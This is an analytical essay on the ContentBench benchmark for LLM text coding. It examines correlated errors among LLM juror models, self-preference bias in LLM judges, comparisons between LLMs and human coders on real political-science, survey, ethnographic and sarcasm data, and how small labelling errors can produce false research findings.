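The calculation assumes that a mistake by one juror doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. Haman calls the jurors independent, and each labeled the posts without access to the others' answers, but that doesn't guarantee that their mistakes are unrelated.

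Mistakes are also unlikely to spread evenly over the four wrong labels, since the usual mistake on sarcastic posts is probably "genuine praise". If all mistakes went to one label, three jurors who each err 5% of the time, independently of one another, would agree on it about 125 times in a million (0.05³). That is 16 times as often as with an even spread, but still negligible, so the main danger is that the jurors' mistakes are correlated.

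The jury's three models agreed unanimously on 96.5% of the core candidates, but that rate doesn't show how independent they are. Models with unrelated errors would reach it if each got about 1.2% of posts wrong, while models with nearly identical errors could reach it even if each got many more wrong.

Requiring each core label to match the requested category adds a further safeguard. A wrong label could enter only if the writer produced a post that didn't fit the requested category and all three jurors labeled it as if it did. Suppose the writer makes this mistake 5% of the time. Suppose also that the jurors share all their mistakes, misread 5% of posts, and choose the requested label in a quarter of those cases. A wrong label would then enter about 6 times in 10,000 (0.05 × 0.05 ÷ 4). The hard-sarcasm posts probably had the same protection, since Haman treated "sarcastic critique" as the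 correct answer for every candidate.

This is the best argument for the labels, but it depends on the writer and the jurors being separate sources of evidence, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote posts and served as jurors. If GPT-5 associates certain phrases with sarcasm, it will tend to put them in the sarcastic posts it writes and to label posts that contain them as sarcastic.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

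Language models share mistakes far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured this on two collections of multiple-choice answers. In one, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the other, which covered 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The jury consists of three highly accurate models from different companies.

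The rate was higher still in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that failed the same question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from the same three companies as the jury's models, on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means a perfect match. For human forecasters, the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

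Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, ran the test closest to ContentBench's procedure. Nine models from seven families read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct. To express how much the models' errors overlapped, Kohli calculated how many independent votes the group was worth:

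independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. Nine models with independent errors would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

The nine included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of ContentBench's jurors, as well as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which come from the companies that made the other two jurors. Claude's and Gemini's errors were the most correlated of any pair, at 0.60. The error correlations among these three models average about 0.57, so by Kohli's formula a jury of the three would be equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

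If ContentBench's jurors had the same correlation and each erred on 5% of posts, the chance that any two would err on the same post is:

0.05² + 0.57 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.03

All three models would then be wrong on 9 to 30 of every 1,000 posts. If they were misreading sarcasm as praise, they would usually choose the same wrong label too. Requiring the label to match the requested category would still remove many of these posts.

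Kohli's 9.1% almost certainly overstates the risk for ContentBench. People disagreed moderately or strongly on two thirds of Kohli's sentence pairs, so many people may also have chosen a label counted as wrong. ContentBench's posts are much clearer. But the models' errors also overlapped on easy items. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more similar, which is relevant because all three of ContentBench's jurors are reasoning models.

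People share errors too, but less than models do. By the same formula, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answers came from the same group of people.

### What a jury can't correct

A jury of models works better if its members have different weaknesses. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 models judge which of two chatbot answers was safer, using 2,303 pairs that people had also judged. They then made superficial changes to the answers, such as adding an apology to the start while leaving any harmful content in place. When GPT-4 Turbo compared an answer with the same answer plus an apology, it nearly always rated the apologetic version as safer.

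Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tested three juries. The best had only three members, chosen partly because two had opposite biases about answer order. It was much harder to sway than most single models, but apologies and answer order still affected it. Haman cites this study and accepts that juries reduce such problems but do not remove them.

Haman chose three strong models from different companies, but the paper reports no test of whether their weaknesses differ. The three published sarcastic posts share a formula, and all three models might label such posts correctly by recognising it, without judging whether the evidence is weak. Haman could test for this by replacing the weak results with strong ones, keeping the rest of the wording, and checking whether the models still call the posts sarcastic.

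Any wrong labels would matter most at the top of the leaderboard. Suppose ten of the 1,000 labels are wrong. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the jury on 455 posts, so it would still be wrong on at least 445, and Haman's inference would hold. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview disagreed on only two, so it would have repeated at least eight of the jury's ten mistakes, and the jury could be wrong about both posts on which they disagreed. A coder who labelled every post correctly would score 99.0%, level with GPT-5 Mini in fifth place.

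*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves more generally that if a judge scores a share r of answers correctly, researchers can be sure of the order of two models only when their scores differ by more than 2 × (1 − r). If 99% of ContentBench's labels are right, the scores must differ by more than 2 percentage points, and the first nine models are all within 1.8 points of one another. This threshold is for the worst case, in which the wrong labels help one model and hurt the other as much as possible.

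The worst case can arise when the tested models are better than the judge, because a model loses a point each time it avoids one of the judge's mistakes. Dorner and colleagues show this with an extreme example in which there are only two possible answers and every tested model gets right everything the judge gets right. The judge then ranks the models in the reverse of the correct order.

Human labels can correct a judge's scores, but the saving is limited. Researchers can have people label a sample, measure how far the judge's scores are off and adjust for the difference. This reduces the number of human labels they need by at most a factor of:

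1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. When the judge is no more accurate than the model it assesses, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor can't exceed 2. If measuring a model directly takes 1,000 human labels, measuring it with the judge's help still takes at least 500.

The limit doesn't apply when a strong judge assesses a much weaker model. Many of the 59 models are clearly much weaker than the jurors at recognising sarcasm, so the jury's labels are probably good enough to assess them. But those labels are a poor substitute for human labels when assessing the leading models, which may be as accurate as the jury on these posts.

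### Whether the benchmark favours Google's models

Six of the top ten models are Google's, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was both a writer and a juror, so the benchmark might favour models related to it.

Several studies have found that models favour text written by themselves or by related models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models score more than 5,000 answers, and used human scores to allow for differences in quality. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of related models, but Llama and Mistral models did not favour answers from related models.

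Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found family preference in all four families they tested, including Llama. Across 9,312 comparisons, a model received on average 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from other judges. Familiarity may be part of the reason, since text by related models was easier for judges to predict, and the measured effect shrank by 61% when they accounted for this. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer made almost no difference.

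These judges were rating quality, however, while ContentBench's jurors only chose a category. Google's juror, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had limited influence because every label required a unanimous vote. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 voted for every label in the benchmark too, so removing Gemini from the jury would not change any of them. Gemini's vote could only keep posts out, and the whole jury rejected only 18 core candidates. The number it rejected for the hard-sarcasm split is unknown.

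Google's models are more likely to have benefited from the half of the posts that Gemini wrote. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then compared each model's results on its own tests with its results on tests written by people. The models did better on their own tests, by about 10% of the average model's score in mathematics and 6% in language. Wrong answer keys explained 67% of this advantage in mathematics and 80% in language, because models repeated the mistakes they had made when writing the keys. Topics and writing style explained the rest.

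ContentBench is fairly well protected against wrong answer keys of this kind, because one model's mistake can't set a label. Style and choice of topics could still give models an advantage, which was about 1.4% of the average score in the language test. That is small, but the leader on ContentBench is only 1.1 points ahead of GLM 4 32B, the best model from a company that made none of the jurors.

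In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, all three translated them into English, and the model that had written the texts judged the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first. This advantage was smaller when a separate scoring program judged the translations, so both writing the texts and judging the translations contributed to it.

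Xu and colleagues attribute the writing advantage to the narrow range of phrases that models use in languages they know poorly. They report that such patterns are minimal in widely used languages, which is reassuring for a benchmark in English. But the models scored so close to perfect in those languages that any advantage was hard to measure. The top models on ContentBench also score close to perfect, so an advantage would be hard to measure there too.

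The leaderboard shows no sign of a large family effect. GLM 4 32B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 235B rank sixth to eighth, each with at least 98.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the same two roles as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet GPT-5 Nano ranks 45th and Google's Gemma 3 4B ranks 55th. Anthropic, which made the third juror, has no model on the list. A small effect is still possible. An advantage of one or two points couldn't give a high rank to a model that misses most of the sarcasm, but it could decide the first few places.

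Separate scores for the posts written by GPT-5 and by Gemini would help show whether the choice of writer affects the results, but Haman's paper doesn't report them. The leader made only two errors, so the comparison would be more informative for models that made more. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B, for example, missed 110 posts. If it did clearly better on Gemini's posts than on GPT-5's, and GPT-4o-mini did the opposite, the choice of writer would probably be affecting the scores.

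### What people coding the posts would add

A misreading shared by three strong models would probably look plausible, so Haman, who checked with the labels in view, was unlikely to catch it. Blind coders, who see neither the jury's labels nor one another's, would have to recognise the sarcasm themselves.

The best way to settle the matter would be to have several trained people code all 1,000 posts blind. At one minute per post, each would need about 17 hours, so three coders would cost about $1,000 at $20 an hour. They should use the same five definitions as the jury and know enough statistics to recognise a weak result. Adding posts of sincere praise would also help, because 600 of the 1,000 posts are sarcastic and coders who notice this may start to expect sarcasm.

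Coding only a sample would be cheaper but would not establish how the leading models rank. If the coders checked 200 posts and found no wrong labels, the other 800 could still contain a dozen or so.

If the coders agreed with one another and with the jury on nearly every post, the leading model's 99.8% score would be good evidence that a cheap model can code these posts as trained people do. If they agreed with one another but not with the jury on 20 posts, Haman could correct those labels and recalculate the scores from the models' saved answers, including answers from models Google has since withdrawn. If the coders often disagreed with one another, the posts would be less clear to people than the jury's agreement suggests, and a single label per post would be hard to defend as the standard.

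In May 2026 the ContentBench website showed no results from people who had taken its quiz. Such results would be much weaker evidence than blind coding by trained people, because anyone can take the quiz and only 20 of its 100 posts are sarcastic. Even a person who recognised all 20 could have a true recall as low as 84%.

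## Whether the result carries over to real texts

The 99.8% would apply only to posts like ContentBench's, even if trained people confirmed all the jury's labels. Haman describes this first dataset as narrow, with short, synthetic, English-only posts in five categories. Each post also makes a single point, and the writing prompt and the jury together kept out nearly all borderline cases.

Real collections lack most of the features that make ContentBench's posts easier to code. People praise one part of a paper and attack another in the same post, refer to things a stranger can't know about, and make typos. The codebook may have 20 categories, several of which fit the same text. But ContentBench is harder than most collections in one respect, because 60% of its posts are sarcastic.

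The most direct test would have people and models sort real comments on research papers into ContentBench's five categories. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so the evidence has to come from other tasks.

### Thirty-four tasks from political science

In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) measured how well language models reproduced the existing labels for 34 coding tasks from published papers, replication archives and public datasets. Some tasks were simple, such as deciding whether a tweet was uncivil. In others, the model had to choose one of 12 types of political violence for a Pakistani news story, or one of 50 issues for a British voter's survey answer.

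Nine models coded the same texts in May 2026, one text at a time. Four were commercial services, and Hilbig ran the other five, all open-weight, on a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory. Thirty-one tasks had 500 texts each, and the other three had about 300. The score was F1 for the "yes" category on yes-or-no tasks and macro-F1 on tasks that required choosing one of several labels.

| Model | Where it ran | Mean F1 | Mean agreement with existing labels |
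|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commercial service | 0.668 | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Commercial service | 0.660 | 77.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Laptop | 0.648 | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Commercial service | 0.647 | 77.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Laptop | 0.639 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Commercial service | 0.632 | 74.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Laptop | 0.629 | 74.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | Laptop | 0.608 | 74.9% |
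| Qwen3 30B-A3B | Laptop | 0.593 | 74.4% |

The models scored close together on the 34 tasks. GPT-5.5 had a mean F1 only 0.028 higher than the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, though it cost about $71 to run on all the tasks, compared with about $4 for Nano. On ContentBench, by contrast, GPT-5 Mini scored 58.5 percentage points higher than GPT-5 Nano.

Scores varied far more between tasks than between models. The best score on a task ranged from 0.974, for judging whether one statement about a political event followed from another, to 0.455, for spotting populist rhetoric in Italian party manifestos.

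Scores generally fell as the number of categories increased. On the simplest tasks, which had short instructions and fewer than three categories in regular use, the commercial models averaged 0.70 and the local ones 0.67. On the most complex tasks, which had at least eight categories in regular use or allowed several labels per text, the commercial models averaged 0.57 and the local ones 0.52.

Some of this fall probably occurs because macro-F1 gives every category equal weight. If 500 texts are spread over 50 categories, some categories will contain only one or two texts, and a single mistake can reduce such a category's F1 to zero. On the British survey answers, GPT-5.5 gave the existing label 94.6% of the time, but its macro-F1 was only 0.547.

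The results are encouraging for researchers who want to run a model on their own machine. The best local model matched or beat the best commercial one on nine of the 34 tasks, and on average the best commercial model was ahead by only 0.015. The gap was about 0.05 on the most complex tasks. The best models of each kind were chosen after the results were known, so a researcher who has to choose in advance would do somewhat worse. Gemma 4 31B, the best local model overall, was compressed to about 4 bits per parameter and took about 29 minutes for a typical task. At that speed, 50,000 texts would take two days.

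GPT-5.5 led on 13 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on eight and Mistral Small on three, although Mistral Small ranked only seventh on average. Many of these leads were too small to be reliable, which is one reason Hilbig calls a model's overall rank "a weak decision rule for applied coding". The same caution applies to ContentBench's ranking.

Formatting failures also depended on the task. Pipal and colleagues found that many models can code 25 or more tweets per prompt. But when Hilbig put ten news stories about protests in each prompt, GPT-5.5's answers were unusable for 68% of the stories.

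### Why 0.67 can't be set against 99.8%

The fairest comparison between ContentBench and real texts uses agreement with the existing labels for both. Claude Sonnet 4.6's mean agreement on real texts was 77.7%, about 22 percentage points below the 99.6% that ContentBench's leader reached on the core split. The larger drop of about a third is not a loss of accuracy, because it compares agreement on ContentBench with F1 on real texts. In a yes-or-no task, F1 ignores the sentences that a model correctly labels "no". On Italian manifestos, for example, Mistral Small matched the existing label for 90.4% of sentences but had an F1 of only 0.455.

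Harder categories partly explain the lower agreement on real texts. GPT-5.5 matched the existing labels on 73.0% of the stories sorted into 12 types of political violence. The codebook for those types separates a riot from a "violent political demonstration" by whether the police were involved. A model can read a story correctly and still choose the wrong label if it doesn't apply a rule like this.

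Imperfect labels account for another part. ContentBench excluded every post on which the jury disagreed. A typical research dataset keeps the texts its coders found difficult, along with any mistakes they made, so even a perfect coder would score below 100% on it.

The models may also have followed slightly different rules from the original coders. For 29 of the 34 tasks, Hilbig wrote the prompt from a codebook, a set of label definitions or a description of the task, because the original instructions weren't available in a usable form or didn't suit a prompt. On the other hand, many of the datasets are public, so the models may have seen the labels during training, which could inflate their scores.

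The narrow spread between models suggests that something other than their ability limits the scores. If stronger models could easily fix the errors, GPT-5.5 should have scored much higher than GPT-5.4 Nano. The cause could be wrong labels, texts that allow more than one reading, or weaknesses that all nine models share. These explanations are hard to tell apart because Hilbig compared the models' answers with a single set of labels.

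### How often people agree on the same texts

Nakamura and colleagues can separate them better because three doctoral students in political science independently coded every text. The study took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text contained negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, and drew 100 texts at random from each study's collection. Thirteen models coded the same texts with the same codebooks as the students.

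The models were Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5; GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini; and seven open-weight models, including Gemma 3 27B, GPT-OSS-20B and the much older Mistral 7B.

People often disagreed on the 14 questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric, which is no better than chance. Only three questions reached 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

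Nakamura and colleagues split the studies into two groups of seven according to how well people agreed:

| | People with one another | Models with people |
|---|---|---|
| More reliable questions, mean alpha | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64, except Mistral 7B |
| Less reliable questions, mean alpha | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44, except Mistral 7B |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the models roughly kept pace with the people, and both did badly on the less reliable questions.

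To find out where the disagreements fell, Nakamura and colleagues set one person's labels aside and counted a text as clear if the other two people agreed on it and ambiguous if they didn't. They then checked how often each model matched the person set aside, and repeated this for all three people. On the more reliable questions, the models' average agreement with the person set aside was 0.89 for clear texts and 0.66 for ambiguous ones. On the less reliable questions, it was 0.81 and 0.65.

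When two people split on a yes-or-no question, a third person's label decides the majority. On texts that divided people, the models chose the majority's label about two thirds of the time, while guessing would have matched it half the time.

The models also disagreed with one another more often on these texts. On the more reliable questions, two models picked at random from the 13 would label about 8% of the texts differently where people were unanimous, and about 27% where people were split. This supports the explanation that many texts are ambiguous, though models can also share mistakes on texts that people find easy.

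Clearer instructions helped both people and models. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of the less reliable questions, whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics. They sharpened the definitions and added rules about what to include and exclude, along with guidance on mixed cases. When everyone coded the texts again, alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models improved too, and several reached an alpha of between 0.54 and 0.64 with people. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B got worse, perhaps because they could not handle the longer instructions.

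The human coders had written the new codebook and had already seen the texts once, which may explain some of their improvement. Earlier exposure can't explain the models' improvement, because a model retains nothing from an earlier run. The models' improvement is therefore a good reason to try a longer prompt on ContentBench.

Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who each coded 20 texts from one study. They disagreed more on the texts that had divided the students or the models, but they matched the students less often than the models did. The crowd workers may have paid less attention, so this comparison gives little reason to replace trained coders.

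The study has several weaknesses as a test of replacement. The three students are the paper's authors, and they deliberately did no training or pilot coding together, so that they would have no information the models lacked. A trained team would probably have agreed more often. Each question had 100 texts, so changing one label can move alpha a lot when a category is rare. The authors wrote the codebooks from the published articles with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested, although they found the same pattern in three studies that had original, more detailed codebooks.

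### The texts ContentBench leaves out

In the 14 studies, any two of the three coders gave a text the same label 81% of the time on average. There were only two possible labels, so all three coders agreed on about 72% of texts. ContentBench's jury was unanimous on 96.5% of the core candidates. Shared errors among the jurors may explain part of the difference, but most of it is probably because the posts were clear-cut.

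ContentBench therefore measures performance on the clear cases, where models do well, and leaves out the cases that cause the most disagreement. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose 72% of a collection is clear and 28% divides people. If a model matches the reference label on 99.8% of the clear texts and the majority's label on 66% of the rest, its agreement on the whole collection is:

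0.72 × 99.8% + 0.28 × 66% ≈ 90%

The 66% is an average over 13 models on other tasks, so the result is only an illustration. A score of 90% wouldn't show that a person would have done better, because people disagree about how to code the same texts. But a researcher who expected 99.8% would be wrong about nearly one text in ten.

### Survey answers

Real answers to a survey question are even shorter than ContentBench's posts, yet people found them much harder to code. *A Golden Era for Open-Ended Questions?* (Hudde and Taflinger, 2026) used 1,419 answers from Americans aged 20 to 33 about whether they would date a supporter of the other political party. Half the answers had 11 words or fewer. Hudde and Taflinger developed 15 codes, discussed their disagreements, and settled on a reference label for every answer. Two master's students and eight models then coded all the answers using the same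 two pages of instructions.

Some answers show what synthetic posts leave out. One respondent was willing to date a Republican "as long as they have common sense". The researchers coded this as depending on the situation, though a quick reader might take it as a yes. Another wrote, "It be divided it going to be agreement if say something wrong", which the researchers coded as unclear. About one answer in ten received that code, and ContentBench has no category for unclear texts.

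Hudde and Taflinger measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. The students scored 0.65 and 0.66 against the researchers' labels, and 0.60 against each other. Claude Opus 4.5 (0.72), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.71) and GPT-5.2 all did significantly better than the students. Mistral Large 3 scored slightly higher than the students, but the difference could be due to chance.

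The cheap models GPT-5 Nano and Mistral Small 4 scored considerably below the students, and the three models that clearly beat the students exceed ContentBench's price ceiling for low-cost models. Even so, Claude Opus 4.5 coded all 1,419 answers for $1.70, or about $60 per 50,000 answers.

The two students and the researchers all gave the same code to only 55.6% of the answers. Models matched the researchers' codes very often on those answers and much less often on the others, as Nakamura and colleagues also found. Nearly every model improved, mostly on the ambiguous answers, when the prompt included 200 answers that the researchers had already coded. GPT-5 Nano did not improve.

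This is probably the best evidence that a strong model can do the work of student assistants on a real project. But it covers one survey question in one country, and the researchers who set the reference labels also designed the codes. A student who disagreed with them on a borderline answer may have had good reasons.

### Longer texts and vaguer categories

Models did much worse on descriptions of rituals written by anthropologists. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 567 excerpts about rituals in 73 cultures. They asked about 121 features, such as whether the ritual was a funeral, whether people danced, and how aroused the participants were. Half the excerpts were longer than 650 words, about eight times the length of a ContentBench post.

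DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-OSS 120B had the best mean F1 on the 115 features in the larger of two datasets. Both reached 0.41 when the researchers took the most common answer from ten runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.39 and GPT-5 Nano 0.37. The best models scored above 0.60 on groups of features that the texts usually describe openly, such as a ritual's purpose or its movements. Scores were below 0.30 for psychological discomfort and level of arousal, which a coder has to infer.

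Two people had independently coded six other features, all about people doing something in unison. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.57 and ranged from 0.25 for general movement to 0.92 for singing together. The models also tended to do worse on the features that people found difficult. Even on singing, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached an F1 of only 0.75. Kappa and F1 are different measures, so the size of the gap between the people and the models is uncertain, but ambiguity can't explain all the models' errors on a feature that people coded almost identically.

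These results also show that ContentBench's ranking can be a poor predictor of performance elsewhere. GPT-5 Nano ranked 45th on ContentBench but had the highest score of the seven models on those six features, at 0.54. Llama 3.2 3B, which ranked 46th, was among the worst on the rituals and reported some features in nearly every text.

Goodall and colleagues gave the models only short definitions, without the examples and rules of a full codebook. For almost all of the 115 features, a single expert set the labels. Better instructions or newer models might raise the scores, and Anthropic has already replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5. But an F1 of 0.41 is so low that a researcher would need strong new evidence before relying on a model for this work.

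News frames, the angles from which articles present a subject, fall somewhere between survey answers and rituals in how hard they are to code. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (Kunjar, Smith and colleagues, 2025) identified seven frames in American news coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic, such as failures of the public health system and stories about individual patients. An article could contain several frames.

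Two of the researchers coded 100 articles and reached an average kappa of 0.57, which rose to 0.84 after they discussed their disagreements and coded again. Compared with one researcher's final labels, Claude Sonnet 4.0 scored 0.63, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.52 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.46.

Claude therefore did about as well as a human coder who had not yet talked to the other coder. The second human figure is less independent than the first because the coders had by then discussed their coding, but that discussion also gave them a shared understanding that the models lacked. Kunjar and colleagues tried to produce the same effect by giving models human feedback or training them on 400 labelled articles, but neither method came close to this effect.

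Scores varied widely around the average, depending on the frame. Claude scored 0.95 on the frame about racial disparities and the stigma of the name "monkeypox", slightly above the 0.90 that people scored after discussion. It scored 0.42 on the frame about how the country should prepare for and respond to the epidemic, where people scored 0.74. The first frame involves recognisable words and topics, while the second covers a whole debate, with articles on either side.

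Deciding whether an article was mainly about mpox was much easier, and Claude scored 0.88. A simple program that was trained on 300 labelled articles and looks only at which words appear scored 0.90. A language model may be unnecessary for a category that depends on vocabulary.

Some categories are hard for both people and models to label consistently. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) examined how writers express evaluations and judged neither human nor model labels reliable enough to train a classifier, because agreement was too low. The paper recommends that instructions state whether coders should mark evaluations that a writer only implies. Sarcasm raises the same problem because its evaluation is nearly always implied.

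### Sarcasm without the clues

ContentBench's sarcastic posts usually include the evidence a reader needs to recognize the sarcasm, such as a tiny effect or a result that depends on one participant. Much sarcasm comes without such evidence. In *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis* (Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues, 2025), 33 people, most of them with doctorates, rated how sarcastic 25 sentences were on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement was low among the people (alpha = 0.25) and equally low among the models, which included GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

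One sentence was "You've really outdone yourself this time." Nobody can tell whether that is sarcastic without knowing what the person did. In a real conversation, the earlier messages might make it obvious, so a researcher who gives a coder only the post makes the task harder than necessary.

The study is weaker evidence about real posts than it may seem. The researchers wrote the sentences or adapted them from existing collections, and a five-point scale leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between sarcastic and sincere. Most sentences also received fairly high ratings, and alpha tends to be low when the items differ little. The models date from August 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do.

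People can agree well on sarcasm in the right conditions. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), three native speakers of Yorùbá, a West African language, judged whether 436 texts were sarcastic. They were unanimous on 83% of the texts, so a benchmark that kept only unanimous items would have lost the other 17%.

Newer models still have trouble with sarcasm that depends on more than the words. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) includes tests on two collections in which sound and images matter as well as text. Without special training, the best of four models, Qwen3-Omni-30B, reached a macro-F1 of 0.63 on one collection and 0.65 on the other. Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, for the task raised its scores from 0.55 to 0.72 and from 0.52 to 0.77. The scores without training are far below the 99.8% reached on ContentBench, but the two can't be compared directly because ContentBench only requires a model to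 read text.

None of these studies tested current models on sarcasm in ordinary English posts, so it is still largely unknown how far ContentBench's sarcasm scores carry over to such posts.

### Models that find too much

Weak models on ContentBench usually fail by overlooking sarcasm. On several other tasks, models made the opposite mistake and put texts in a category where they didn't belong. Most of the models that coded rituals did this, as did the open-weight models that coded news frames.

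The result also held for real tweets. *A Bayesian latent class analysis approach for assessing the accuracy* covers 801 Canadian tweets from 2020 and 2021 about public health measures, which five people and a language model coded as supportive, neutral or opposed. The people agreed only moderately, with a chance-corrected score of 0.44, so the researchers estimated each coder's accuracy from the overall pattern of labels without treating any one person's labels as correct.

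By that estimate, the model found 63% of the tweets that opposed the measures, more than most of the people did. But it wrongly marked 16% of the other tweets as opposing them, while no person made that mistake on more than about 6%.

A moderate tendency to overuse one label lowers a model's score by only a few points on ContentBench's core split, where each category holds a fifth of the posts. In a collection where the category applies to one text in 50, the same tendency could easily lead the model to apply the label wrongly more often than correctly.

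### Other languages

*SarcasTraps* (2026) tests hate speech detection in Turkish. GPT-4.1's F1 for hate speech was 0.90 on examples without sarcasm and 0.67 on sarcastic ones. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 0.85 to 0.62. Both models caught most of the hateful sarcasm (82% for GPT-4.1) but often labelled harmless sarcasm as hateful. GPT-4.1's scores imply that only about 57% of the sarcastic examples it labelled hateful were actually hateful.

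A smaller model trained for the task would not have been a better choice. The trained classifiers' scores in the same study fell to between 0.39 and 0.48 on sarcastic examples, mainly because they missed the hateful ones. The study doesn't show whether Turkish made the task harder, because it has no matching English examples.

Hilbig's results suggest that, for widely used European languages, the category being coded often affects performance more than the language does. The best models reached an F1 of 0.92 at separating criticism from agenda-setting in Greek campaign speeches and 0.89 at detecting toxic tweets about protests in Spanish. They reached only 0.50 at assigning topics to requests for information from the Mexican government, which could each have several topics, and 0.46 on populism in Italian manifestos. On three of these four tasks, the best model ran on the laptop.

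## Whether small labelling errors change research findings

A model that makes more mistakes in one group than in another can create a false difference between them, as in the earlier example of sarcasm about psychology and physics papers. Whether that misleads a study depends on how large the false difference is compared with chance variation.

### Why overall accuracy is not enough

Suppose the sociologist now has 25,000 posts about each field, 10% of them sarcastic in each case. The model never labels a sincere post as sarcastic, but it finds 95% of the sarcastic posts about psychology and only 75% of those about physics.

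| | Psychology | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic posts | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Sarcastic posts the model finds | 2,375 | 1,875 |
| Sarcastic posts the model misses | 125 | 625 |
| Share of sarcasm the study reports | 9.5% | 7.5% |

The model makes 750 errors in 50,000 posts, so its accuracy is 98.5%. But the study reports a difference of 2 percentage points where there is none. The standard error of that difference is:

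√(0.095 × 0.905 ÷ 25,000 + 0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 25,000) ≈ 0.0025

The false difference is therefore about eight standard errors. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it exceeds about two standard errors, so the test would strongly support a wrong finding. Collecting more posts would make this worse, because the standard error would shrink while the false difference stayed the same.

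Now suppose the model labels 99.8% of the posts correctly and makes 100 errors. In the worst case, all 100 are sarcastic posts about physics that the model fails to label as sarcastic. The study would then report sarcasm rates of 10.0% and 9.6%, a false difference of about 1.5 standard errors. That difference is not statistically significant on its own, so 99.8% accuracy would be reassuring if it held on the researcher's own texts.

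It would still not rule out a false finding, because chance variation between samples can add to the model's bias. If sarcasm were equally common in both fields and the sociologist drew many pairs of samples, about 32% of the pairs would show a significant difference, against 5% for a coder who made no errors. The same number of errors distorts results more when a category is rare. If only 1% of posts were sarcastic, the same 100 errors would produce a false difference of five standard errors.

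Errors unrelated to the groups being compared usually do less harm, because they shrink a real difference rather than create a false one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a new antibiotic multiplied the odds of a bad reaction by 2.7. Labels from a coder who was 85% accurate and made random errors gave the closest estimate, 1.9. The estimate was 1.4 with a coder who was 93.6% accurate but missed more reactions among patients on the new drug, and 4.2 with one who was 93.8% accurate but missed more among the other patients.

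Yang and Wang then had eight language models recode the texts from two published studies. One was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 American pupils, whose essays had been scored by trained people. The human scores gave an effect of 0.44. The scores from all eight models also showed a benefit, but a smaller one, with estimates from 0.19 to 0.35. GPT-OSS-120B's scores correlated best with the human ones, but its estimate was not the closest to the original.

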